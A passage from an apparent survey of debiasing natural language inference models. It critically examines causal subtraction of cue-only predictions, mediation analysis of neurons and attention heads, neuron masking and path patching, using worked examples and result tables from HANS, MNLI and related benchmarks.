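More than four fifths of the gain on HANS comes from the constituent pairs, and d′ hardly rises even on those. On PAWS, the model stopped recognizing a quarter of the paraphrases and recognized more of the non-paraphrases, but became no better at telling the two apart. These results are little evidence that the model learned a new skill. However, d′ assumes that the model's scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance, and each HANS row pools five kinds of non-entailment, so averaging could hide real progress on one of them.

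Interpolated learning may differ from product of experts and confidence regularization. It raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.5% on stress tests like those of Naik and colleagues, while the other two methods slightly lowered it. Accuracy by label would show whether the model has also become better at telling the labels apart.

HANS cannot distinguish weaker reliance on overlap from a general shift away from predicting "entailment", because all of its pairs have complete overlap. The two debiasing masks that helped most on HANS lowered performance on negated entailments by 3 to 5 points. This hints at a general shift, but weaker reliance on overlap could have the same effect if many of those hypotheses repeat the premise's words. Entailed pairs with little overlap would be a better test, because a general shift should reduce how many of them the model labels "entailment", while weaker reliance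 on overlap alone should not.

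## Subtracting the prediction of a cue-only model

A researcher can also make a model less likely to answer "entailment" without retraining it. A cue-only model estimates how strongly complete overlap favours each label, and the researcher subtracts that estimate from the main model's output for each prediction. Several groups describe this as causal mediation analysis, treating the subtracted part as the cue's direct effect and the remainder as its indirect effect. The mediator is the text of the sentence pair instead of the gold label, which changes what both effects mean.

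### The text as mediator

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues draw a causal graph in which an annotation artifact A, such as heavy overlap, affects the text X that a worker writes, and a model predicts Y from that text. This is the indirect path, A → X → Y. They also draw a direct arrow from A to Y because a classifier given only the artifact can predict labels considerably better than chance.

In one example, the premise is "The nurse near the singer walked" and the hypothesis is "The singer walked." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, which suggests entailment, but the premise leaves open whether the singer walked.

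The method comes from visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, give the example of a system that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of some green bananas, because most bananas in its training data were yellow. They trained a network with separate branches for the question, the image and the two together, and at test time subtracted the effect of the question alone. The question is a separate input to that network and can affect the answer without the image, whereas BERT receives only the two sentences and has no separate input for word overlap.

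### A worked example with three labels

For each label, let b be the probability from the cue-only model and m the probability from the main model. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues combine them with a formula from Niu and colleagues:

Y(a, x) = log σ(b + m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

They also need values for the situation in which the artifact or the text is absent, written a* and x*. They do not write a new sentence without the artifact. They replace the corresponding model's output with one third for every label, as if that model were guessing. The effects are then

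TE = Y(a, x) − Y(a*, x*)

PDE = Y(a, x*) − Y(a*, x*)

TIE = TE − PDE = log σ(b + m) − log σ(b + 1/3).

The pure direct effect (PDE) is another name for the natural direct effect. The corrected answer is the label with the largest total indirect effect (TIE).

Suppose the cue-only model gives the nurse example the probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, as in the earlier invented example of complete overlap, and the main model slightly prefers entailment:

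| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only model, b | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model, m | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| log σ(b + m) | −0.250 | −0.467 | −0.589 |
| log σ(b + 1/3) | −0.279 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Total effect | 0.165 | −0.052 | −0.175 |
| Pure direct effect | 0.135 | −0.085 | −0.085 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.029 | 0.033 | −0.089 |

The answer changes from entailment to neutral because log σ rises more slowly as its input grows. The main model raises entailment from 0.33 to 0.46, but the cue-only model already gives entailment 0.80, so this adds only 0.029 to log σ. The main model raises neutral from 0.33 to 0.42, which adds 0.033 because the cue-only model gives neutral only 0.10.

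With the constant at one third, a label's total indirect effect is positive exactly when the main model gives that label a probability above one third. The correction can therefore change the answer only if the main model's second choice is also above one third. If the main model gives entailment 70%, the answer stays entailment whatever the cue-only model predicts.

### Treating the model as the cause

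In their second variant, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues compare two models instead of two states of the text. They ask how the prediction would differ if one used the deep network instead of the cue-only model:

TE_model = m − c × b,

where c sets the strength of the subtraction. With c = 1, the nurse example gives −0.34 for entailment, 0.32 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Entailment now has to lead neutral by more than 70 points to win, because the cue-only model's probabilities for the two labels differ by 0.70. With c = 0.2, a lead of more than 14 points is enough.

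Subtracting the cue-only model's prediction at full strength can easily overcorrect. If the main model gives entailment 0.80, neutral 0.15 and contradiction 0.05, and the cue-only model gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the differences are 0, 0.05 and −0.05. The corrected answer is then neutral, although the main model gives entailment a probability of 80%.

The first variant also has a strength parameter, which replaces the constant of one third. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues tune both parameters on MNLI validation data so that the cue's part of the calculation is about as confident as the prediction it corrects. They say this limits how much bias the method removes, but on HANS it does so only in the second variant. For ordinary BERT, tuning lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 68.1% with the second variant and raised it from 65.9% to 66.7% with the first.

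An extremely high constant leaves the bias in place, as Niu and colleagues argue, because log σ is nearly flat there and the subtraction hardly distinguishes the labels. With an extremely low constant, log σ(t) is almost equal to t, so the formula subtracts the cue-only model's scores in full. Niu and colleagues argue that the bias remains in this case too, but they replace the whole term with one large negative number for every answer, which discards the differences between answers.

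### Results on MNLI and HANS

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues applied both variants to BERT-base after ordinary training and after three of the training methods that weaken shortcuts. The cue-only model was a logistic regression on three features: the share of overlapping words, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether it is a constituent. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, with the mismatched MNLI data as the ordinary test:

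| Training | MNLI: none | MNLI: TIE | MNLI: TE_model | HANS: none | HANS: TIE | HANS: TE_model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.83 | 84.82 | 84.78 | 65.55 | 66.66 | 68.08 |
| Reweighting | 84.84 | 84.84 | 84.80 | 66.96 | 68.18 | 69.47 |
| Product of experts | 84.21 | 84.13 | 83.94 | 69.86 | 70.94 | 72.24 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.10 | 85.03 | 84.92 | 66.32 | 68.23 | 70.99 |

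The gains on HANS are modest but consistent, with almost no loss of accuracy on MNLI. The method also works on trained models that others have published. With the second variant, a public RoBERTa-large rose from 73.1% to 75.1% on HANS and BART-large from 71.4% to 73.7%, and neither changed by more than 0.1 points on MNLI. Anyone who can obtain a model's output probabilities can use the method without access to its weights.

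Subtraction sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary data. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the second variant lowered the accuracy of the model with confidence regularization from 86.4% to 80.7%, and to 67.4% when the strength was not tuned.

The HANS gains come from moving a threshold. Overlap is always complete in HANS, so the three features can take at most four combinations across its 30,000 pairs. Two pairs with the same features receive the same penalty on entailment, even if one is an entailment and the other is not. The subtraction cannot help the model tell them apart. The following table shows what happens when the second variant is added to product-of-experts training, with d′ again measuring how well the model separates entailments from other pairs:

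| HANS pairs | Correct on entailments | Correct on the others | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 94.7% → 91.7% | 75.7% → 79.9% | 2.3 → 2.2 |
| Subsequence | 98.9% → 98.1% | 13.8% → 19.8% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Constituent | 99.1% → 97.3% | 37.0% → 46.7% | 2.0 → 1.8 |

Accuracy rises because BERT labels far too many of these hypotheses as entailed, so a stricter threshold corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Subtraction is still better targeted than a uniform penalty on "entailment", because the penalty it applies depends on overlap. Pairs with little overlap are not penalized, which helps to explain why MNLI accuracy barely changes.

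Threshold shifts of this kind do not need a causal justification. By Bayes' rule, a model's probability for a label combines how common the label is among pairs with the cue and how well the rest of the text fits the label. Dividing by the cue-only model's probability removes the first part. In the nurse example, the ratios are 0.46/0.80, 0.42/0.10 and 0.12/0.10, which rescale to about 10%, 70% and 20%. This is a standard correction for a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues subtract instead of dividing, for much the same purpose.

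### The direct path lies outside the network

The formula for the pure direct effect contains b and the constant but not m, so before tuning it gives the same direct effect for BERT, RoBERTa and a perfect reader that never uses overlap. The effect measures how well a logistic regression predicts MNLI labels from overlap. Tuning makes the result depend on the main model, but only through that model's average confidence.

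If BERT itself relies on overlap, it has to detect the overlap by reading the text. Because the text is the mediator, that shortcut belongs to the indirect effect, which the method keeps. The direct arrow exists only because the researchers added a second model. In the system of Niu and colleagues, the question-only branch helps produce the original answer, so subtracting its contribution removes something that was part of that answer. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues subtract the second model's prediction from BERT's, even though the second model played no part in producing BERT's prediction. This can still cancel part of BERT's own shortcut if both models favor the same label on the same pairs.

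The interaction between the two predictions also comes from the researchers. If they had simply added the probabilities, the total indirect effect would be

(b + m) − (b + 1/3) = m − 1/3,

and the label with the highest m would always win. The first variant would then do nothing. All of its correction comes from the curve of log σ, which Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues adopted from another task and which describes nothing about how BERT works.

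For the same reason, the answer depends on which indirect effect one chooses. The *pure* indirect effect sets the cue-only model's output to one third throughout:

PIE = log σ(1/3 + m) − log σ(2/3).

In the nurse example this gives 0.041 for entailment, 0.029 for neutral and −0.078 for contradiction, so the answer goes back to entailment. This version always gives the same answer as the main model, because log σ(1/3 + m) rises with m. Niu and colleagues show that some earlier methods, including the "learned-mixin" of Clark and colleagues, amount to using this version when they discard the cue-only model at test time. Niu and colleagues prefer the total version because it keeps useful context. For example, a question that begins "what color" should still limit the answers to colours.

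Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues concede that the decomposition is guaranteed only in linear models, and neural networks are not linear. This concession is partly unnecessary, because the total indirect effect is defined as the total effect minus the pure direct effect, so the two sum to the total in any model. To support their approach, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues cite a finding by Vig and colleagues that direct and indirect effects in a small GPT-2 model roughly summed to the total. But those effects passed through parts of the network, so the finding is irrelevant to a formula that combines BERT with a separate logistic regression.

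The choice of a "no treatment" value also affects accuracy. Niu and colleagues tried three versions on VQA-CP, a test in which the common answers differ from those in training. Their base system scored 38.5%. The corrected system scored 55.1% with the same constant for every possible answer, 38.1% with constants that followed the frequency of answers in the training data, and 27.5% when it learned a separate constant for each answer without restriction. Niu and colleagues suggest that equal constants give a safe estimate of the direct effect. The scores support equal constants as an engineering choice, but they do not establish that the system would have guessed without the question.

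### A bias score that rewards uncertainty

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also use the indirect effect to measure how much bias remains. They turn the fused scores into probabilities and divide the probability of the label that the cue favours by that of the most likely alternative:

B = P(entailment) / max[P(neutral), P(contradiction)].

The *average total indirect effect* compares this ratio with and without the main model's reading of the text:

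ATIE = E[B(a, x) / B(a, x*)] − 1.

They interpret a positive value as a preference for the biased label and a value of zero on a balanced test set as no bias. The indirect effect thus serves both as the corrected prediction and as the bias that the correction is supposed to reduce.

One can see the difficulty by calculating the score for some imaginary main models on a balanced set like HANS. The table again uses a cue-only model that gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10:

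| Main model | Score on entailments | Score on the others | ATIE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% sure of entailment | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 50% |
| Always 40% entailment, 30% for each other label | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 50% |
| Always right and 100% sure | 0.311 | −0.262 | 0.024 | 100% |
| Always one third for each label | 0 | 0 | 0 | guessing |

The first two models agree on every pair, but the second scores a tenth as high because it is less confident. The second model's score is almost the same as the perfect model's. A model that has learned nothing gets the ideal score of zero.

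Real results show the same problem. For lexical overlap pairs, adding the first variant to product-of-experts training cut the ATIE from 0.0766 to 0.0007, while accuracy moved only from 85.18% to 85.54%. The final ATIE is small partly because the values for entailed pairs (0.0202) and non-entailed pairs (−0.0188) nearly cancel. On one group of entailed pairs, built with adverbs, the model was always right before and after the subtraction, yet its score fell from 0.309 to 0.025.

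The subtraction makes predictions much less confident. In the nurse example, converting the three total indirect effects into probabilities with the usual softmax gives 34.6%, 34.7% and 30.7%. Even if the main model were certain of entailment, its probability after the subtraction would be only about 40%.

The score is similarly misleading for confidence regularization, which trains a model to be less sure. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, ordinary BERT was right 10.6% of the time and had a score of 0.230. After confidence regularization, BERT was right only 8.2% of the time, so it wrongly accepted more hypotheses, but its score fell to 0.157.

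Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues acknowledge that ATIE gives better scores to models with low confidence. They say this is why it ranks the first variant above the second, although the second is more accurate on HANS. They also warn that someone could use ATIE to certify a biased model. Accuracy by label is a safer guide.

### Adjusting for a hidden common cause

In *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022), Tian, Cao and colleagues combine the subtraction with a change in training. They argue that an unobserved confounder influences both the sentences and their labels, which creates spurious correlations in the training data. They use *backdoor adjustment* to address this confounder during training. At test time, they treat the remaining bias as a direct effect and keep the indirect effect, as in the first variant above.

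Backdoor adjustment replaces the ordinary probability of a label given a text with an average over the values z of the confounder:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z).

The weights P(z) are those of the whole dataset, not those of the examples that contain a given text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurried writers wrote half of all hypotheses and careful writers wrote the other half. Among hypotheses with "not", 90% of those by hurried writers are contradictions, compared with 50% of those by careful writers. Hurried writers use "not" more often, so they wrote 80% of the hypotheses that contain it. The unadjusted share of contradictions among these hypotheses is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The adjusted share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, because it weights each group of writers by its share of the whole dataset.

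This calculation requires knowing which writers were hurried. *Causal Prompting* (2024) notes that backdoor adjustment needs specific values of the confounder. Tian and colleagues describe their confounder as unobserved, so their adjustment can only be as good as the proxy used for it. If the proxy captures word choice but misses a writer's preference for certain topics, correlations with those topics will remain.

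Tian and colleagues tested the combination on NLI and fact verification. They report better results than earlier methods on test sets designed to expose known biases, with no loss on ordinary data. These results, like the gains on HANS, do not establish that the part removed was a direct effect.

Work on causal debiasing has continued. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply it to NLI in *Label-aware debiased causal reasoning for Natural Language Inference*, and *Dual-Debias* applies counterfactual inference to the related task of fact-checking.

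### Estimating the bias from a model's own answers

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs*, measure a cue's effect on the model they want to correct, then subtract it from that model's predictions. They collect examples that contain the cue and have equal numbers of each gold label, average the model's probability for each label, and subtract one third. If the model gave entailment an average probability of 44% on these examples, they would subtract the extra 11 points from its later predictions.

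They call this an indirect effect and keep the direct one, whereas Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use the names the other way round. The names depend on the causal graph. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which studies models that combine text and images, recommends the total indirect effect when the desired path runs through the mediator. In Sun and colleagues' account, a hidden common cause links the cue to the meaning of the sentences, and the meaning determines the answer. In Pearl's terms, the cue then has no direct or indirect effect on the answer.

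The estimate uses the model's own predictions, so a model that ignored the cue and had no favourite label would get a correction near zero. But the estimate cannot separate a response to the cue from a general tendency to answer "entailment". That requires a comparison with examples that lack the cue, which Sun and colleagues provide for sentence length. On balanced data, ChatGPT-4o-latest answered "entailment" for 43.7% of pairs in which the hypothesis was much shorter than the premise and for 31.4% of pairs in which it was much longer. This 12-point gap is better evidence of a response to length than the 10 points by which 43.7% exceeds one third, but it could still reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

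They tested the correction on a new set of 12,000 pairs in which five cues all point to entailment: a short hypothesis, high word overlap, similar meaning, a speculative word such as "might", and a man in a typically male occupation. Since estimating every combination of cues would take too many examples, they assumed that the combined effect is a weighted sum of the individual effects, with one weight for each type of cue. They used only 15 examples to estimate each cue's effect and 90 to set the weights, so the individual estimates could easily be off by several points.

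The table gives accuracy without worked examples in the prompt, when the method knew four of the five cues. It also includes *batch calibration*, an older method that averages a model's scores over a batch of inputs and removes that average, without any causal graph:

| Model | No correction | Batch calibration | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 49.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
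| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.0% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.8% | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2% | 40.3% | 54.8% |

Accuracy on MNLI changed by at most 0.3 points. Without correction, the errors fell mainly on neutral and contradicting pairs, as expected if the cues pull models towards entailment. But the label of each neutral pair depends on a single pronoun. One premise describes Morgan, a scholar who visits the park regularly, and the hypothesis is that "he" might visit the park. The gold label is neutral because the premise does not give Morgan's sex. Many readers would accept the hypothesis without relying on any of the five cues, so some of the low accuracy probably reflects disagreement about the labels.

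Batch calibration achieves nearly 90% of the gain for ChatGPT-4o-latest but only 30% for Qwen3-8B. It does well here because every pair in the test has the same five cues, so the batch average includes their effect. If only some pairs had the cues, batch calibration would still correct every pair by the same amount, whereas the method of Sun and colleagues adjusts each pair according to its cues.

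## Neurons and attention heads that carry a shortcut

Corrections like these change only a model's output. To find where a cue takes effect inside the network, researchers use parts of the network as mediators. A *neuron* here is a single number that the network computes while processing a text, and its *activation* is that number's value for a particular input. An *attention head* is a component that copies information from some words to others. A researcher can overwrite either one during a run and see whether the answer changes.

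### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues developed this approach in a study of gender bias. In their worked example, a language model continues the sentence "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is

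TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To measure the part of the effect that passes through one neuron, the researchers record its activation on the "man" sentence and substitute that value when the model runs on the "nurse" sentence. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's natural indirect effect.

The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

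A large indirect effect through a neuron does not necessarily mean that the neuron carries a shortcut. When the gold label is the mediator, the direct effect measures the shortcut. When a neuron is the mediator, the indirect effect can include both useful and mistaken responses to a cue, because both pass through neurons. This matters little in tests of gender bias that use a word like "nurse", which does not determine anyone's sex, but it matters for word overlap, which often helps determine the correct label.

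### An average state for high overlap

Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, applied the method to BERT-base trained on MNLI, with word overlap as the cue. Swapping one word is not enough here. One of their premises is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road", and giving these a high overlap would mean writing a new hypothesis. They took the substitute activations from other pairs instead:

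1. They selected validation pairs with overlap above the 95th percentile, balanced across the three labels, 115 in all.
2. They ran BERT on these pairs and averaged each neuron's activation. They used only the activations at the marker that opens every input, because BERT's classifier chooses the label from that marker's final state.
3. They ran BERT on ordinary pairs, replaced one neuron's activation with its average, and measured the change in the prediction.

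If y(u) is the amount of bias in the prediction for pair u, and y(u, z*) is the amount after a neuron receives its averaged value z*, the effect is

NIE = E[y(u, z*) / y(u) − 1].

Sae Lim and colleagues do not specify y for NLI. One possibility is the bias ratio of Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, which is the probability of entailment divided by that of the most likely other label. For example, if BERT gives a pair a probability of 0.30 for entailment and 0.50 for neutral, the ratio is 0.60. If the new activation changes these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.48, the ratio rises to 0.69, and the effect for this pair is 0.69/0.60 − 1, or about 0.15.

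Averaging ratios can make a neuron appear to favour one answer when it favours neither. A neuron that doubled the ratio for half the pairs and halved it for the rest would have an average effect of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, whereas the logarithms of those changes would average to zero. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), which also measures the effects of neurons on an NLI classifier, uses log odds ratios and cites a proof that direct and indirect effects then add up to the total effect, even with interactions. As on any other scale, they add up only if one of the two is the "total" version.

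The averaged state also differs from the substitutes that Vig and colleagues used, which came from the same sentence with one word changed. Sae Lim and colleagues write the same value into every pair and acknowledge that this ignores what is particular to each example. The average may even be a state that BERT never reaches. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, a point they never occupy.

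### Why the last layers stand out

Sae Lim and colleagues counted 82,944 neurons in the twelve layers of BERT-base. The strongest effects were in the last two layers, 10 and 11 (numbered from 0). As they changed more neurons at once, the combined effect levelled off at around 10,000 neurons. Models trained with reweighting, product of experts or debiasing masks showed the same pattern across layers, with somewhat smaller effects.

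This pattern probably arises partly because the researchers changed activations only at the opening marker. After a change in layer 2, the marker still takes in information from the other words in nine more layers, which can dilute the change, whereas a change in layer 11 goes almost straight to the classifier. Vig and colleagues instead changed neurons at the word for the profession and found the strongest effects in the word embeddings and the first layer. By the later layers, the relevant information from that word has already reached the other words.

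Position cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the content of the high-overlap average also matters. When Sae Lim and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average from the pairs with the least overlap, the effects on the top neurons were smaller.

### Switching off 700 neurons

Sae Lim and colleagues tested whether they had found the neurons that carry the shortcut by setting the 700 with the largest effects to zero and slightly scaling up the rest. They chose 700, less than 1% of the total, to keep accuracy on MNLI validation data above 80%.

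They also tried *gradient unlearning*, which retrains only the weights that feed directly into those 700 neurons. It uses training pairs that a cue-only model gets right and BERT gets wrong, and it reverses the usual training step, so that BERT's loss on these pairs goes up. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs for ordinary BERT and the two main methods, along with controls that use random neurons or random examples:

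| Change to BERT | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.62% | 59.35% |
| Masking, top 700 neurons | 80.87% | 64.05% |
| Masking, random neurons | 82.65% | 59.27% |
| Unlearning, top 700 neurons | 81.68% | 62.35% |
| Unlearning, random neurons | 82.40% | 59.86% |
| Unlearning, top 700 neurons, random examples | 82.46% | 59.34% |

The ranking is clearly informative, since masking random neurons gives no gain on HANS. But masking random neurons did not affect MNLI accuracy either, so those neurons hardly matter for anything. This control therefore cannot distinguish neurons that carry the shortcut from neurons that matter for the answer in general. A stricter control would use neurons that have little to do with overlap, chosen so that masking them lowers MNLI accuracy as much as masking the top-ranked neurons does.

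The number of masked neurons makes a large difference:

| Neurons masked | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.04% | 61.39% |
| 700 | 80.87% | 64.05% |
| 1,000 | 80.06% | 65.42% |
| 2,500 | 69.39% | 59.55% |
| 5,000 | 54.63% | 53.90% |

The top 100 neurons account for more than two fifths of the gain from 700. At 2,500 neurons, the gain disappears and BERT loses much of its ability to do the task.

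HANS scores are noisy. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.1 points on HANS across three training runs of BERT with product of experts, nearly as large as the 4.7-point gain from masking. However, Sae Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with a masked copy of itself, which removes much of this variation, and report that the gain is statistically significant. Masking also added 3 to 5 points on HANS for models already trained to rely less on overlap. It did not help ordinary BERT on the fact-checking challenge sets, where the cue is particular phrases in the claim.

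### Fewer "entailment" answers

The results by label make the gain on HANS look less impressive. The last column again gives d′, which measures how well the model separates entailments from other pairs:

| HANS pairs | Method | Correct on entailments | Correct on the others | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Masking | 95.01% → 85.53% | 42.64% → 59.56% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Lexical overlap | Unlearning | 95.01% → 92.56% | 42.64% → 51.61% | 1.5 → 1.5 |
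| Subsequence | Masking | 99.67% → 94.98% | 7.60% → 18.76% | 1.3 → 0.8 |
| Subsequence | Unlearning | 99.67% → 99.21% | 7.60% → 11.67% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| Constituent | Masking | 99.65% → 95.72% | 11.50% → 29.72% | 1.5 → 1.2 |
| Constituent | Unlearning | 99.65% → 98.98% | 11.50% → 20.05% | 1.5 → 1.5 |

After masking, BERT separates the two groups less well on all three kinds of pairs. As with subtraction, accuracy rises only because the model answers "entailment" less often. Unlearning leaves d′ almost unchanged, so it too seems mainly to move the threshold.

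The shift may extend beyond pairs with high overlap. Sae Lim and colleagues report that masking narrows the accuracy gap between the two HANS labels from 77.53 to 56.07 points, and they suggest that a smaller gap means less bias towards one label. On MNLI, however, the average gap between entailment and the other two labels grows from 1.33 to 9.01 points, and they do not give its direction. If BERT now does worse on entailments there too, it has become less likely to answer "entailment" on ordinary pairs, most of which have much less overlap than those in HANS.

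The unlearning procedure may itself produce such a shift. Sae Lim and colleagues took the training examples from the label that the cue-only model predicts best, which seems likely to be entailment for a model based on overlap. If so, the examples are entailed pairs that BERT had misclassified as non-entailment, and the reversed training strengthens that error.

### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) added a cue to the training data themselves, so they knew it was spurious. Their task was sentiment classification rather than NLI, with GPT-2 classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

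This was enough to create a strong shortcut. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor's name. The name does not affect the gold label, so these are direct effects.

To trace the shortcut through the network, they used *path patching*. They took positive reviews containing the "negative" actor's name and made copies with a random name of the same length. They then ran GPT-2 on the original, replaced one component's activation with its value from the copy, and controlled which later components received the change. Patching an attention head in the last layer had the largest effect, and patching two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. These heads attended more to the planted name than to a random one and pushed the output towards the label associated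 with it. They relied on information about the name from earlier processing, especially in the first layer.

Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the actor's name cannot reflect later text. One of their example reviews begins with excitement about a film starring Morgan Freeman and ends with the viewer dozing off. If a head copies a label from the position of the name, the ending does not affect that part of the decision.

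They tested the route in both directions. When they ran GPT-2 on reviews with a random name and inserted only the activations along this route, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the planted name was present. The route therefore carries a little over half of the effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative ones. Switching off the heads cut the average loss from the misleading names from 30 points to 6. With the original names, accuracy changed by less than a point for either label.

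Masking neurons in BERT was much less precise than this. An actor's name occupies one place in the text, and removing the heads that respond to it can have little effect on the model's performance. Overlap is a relation between two whole sentences and, unlike the name, is often relevant to the label. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that other shortcuts may work differently.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports a comparable conflict inside larger models, again outside NLI. The study used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which a model might wrongly complete with "frog". Given two possible answers, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct one for 95.2% of the prompts without a negation but only 50.5% of the prompts with a negation. Yet adding the negation moved its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, so the model did process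 the negation.

Attention in the later layers was overriding it. When Zhou and colleagues stopped those layers from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. Across six models, the gain was 8 to 21 points, although they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured the gain. Accuracy on prompts without a negation stayed close to normal, so the models did not simply trade one kind of error for another. The shortcut here is to ignore "not", whereas the usual shortcut in NLI is to treat it as a sign of contradiction.

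### What else comes with high overlap

A neuron can seem to carry a cue when it carries something correlated with that cue. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) study this problem for toxic language in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. Political prompts may attract more toxic replies than others, so a component that responds to politics can look responsible for toxicity. They sorted prompts into three topics and reweighted the data to remove the influence of topic. Responsibility for toxic replies then appeared to be spread over more of the network in both models they tested, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini.

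They call these experiments preliminary, and the toxicity rates of the three topics differed by only about one to two percentage points. They also estimated the effects from recorded activations. When a researcher overwrites a neuron instead, the topic of the text no longer determines the neuron's value, but the examples that supply the new value can still introduce a confounder.

This could easily have happened with the 115 high-overlap pairs. About a third of them are contradictions, and contradictions with such high overlap often come from a negation in only one of the two sentences. The average may therefore partly represent that mismatch. Hypotheses with high overlap may also be unusually short.

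Edited pairs would be a cleaner source of activations. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove a cue from a sentence pair with as few changes as possible while preserving the label, and had another language model check the result. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their gold label. Removing any of three versions of the overlap cue made BERT less likely, on average, to answer "entailment", which is fairly direct evidence of a shortcut. One could record a neuron's activation on the edited pair and write it into a run on the original, much as Vig and colleagues did with "nurse" and "man". Ravuru and Srivastava note, however, that an edit can change other properties of the text, and that they often removed several cues together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

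### Two rocks and one bottle

Testing neurons one at a time can miss some that matter. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away, and someone testing one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke it.

In a hypothetical example, either of two neurons alone raises the probability of entailment from 40% to 70%, and both together raise it to 72%. On a high-overlap pair where both are active, switching off one lowers the probability by only 2 points, while switching off both lowers it by 32. On a pair where neither is active, switching on just one raises it by 30 points. The search by Sae Lim and colleagues switches on one neuron at a time by writing high-overlap values into ordinary pairs, so it would find both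 neurons. It would miss two neurons that have an effect only in combination. Mueller recommends both adding and removing activations, and testing groups of components as well as single ones.

A related problem is that some attention heads take over only after another head has been switched off. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in large language models. The attention heads that Vig and colleagues studied showed little sign of it, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

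*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a model that reads chest X-rays, switching off one head that seemed to respond to a spurious cue changed 5% of predictions, and switching off three changed 10%. But predictions for normal images changed at least as often as predictions for images with the cue. The proposed explanation is that many other components also carry the cue. The same result could occur if the three heads responded to the cue but did not contribute to its effect on the model's predictions.

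### Neurons, heads or directions

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) compare the parts of a network that can serve as mediators. Neurons are easy to list and test, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalized words and the names of animals. There are far fewer attention heads, but each outputs many numbers and usually has several functions. A concept may also correspond to a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to any single neuron. Finding directions requires fitting additional parameters, and there are infinitely many candidates.

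If overlap is spread over many neurons that also encode other information, masking whole neurons destroys some of that information and still leaves part of the cue in place. Setting the neurons to zero may do further damage, because zero is not a neutral value for most neurons. Mueller considers zeroing less principled than using an average or a value from another input.

Directions are not necessarily a more precise target than neurons. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for the cues they had confirmed, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points, compared with less than 2 points when Sae Lim and colleagues masked 700 neurons. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the erasure covered several cues, including negation, and aimed to remove every linear trace of them. The drop in accuracy also depends on the model. On SNLI, the same procedure lowered BERT's accuracy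 from 80.1% to 62.6%, but RoBERTa's only from 84.3% to 82.3%.

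## Internal variables that determine the correct label

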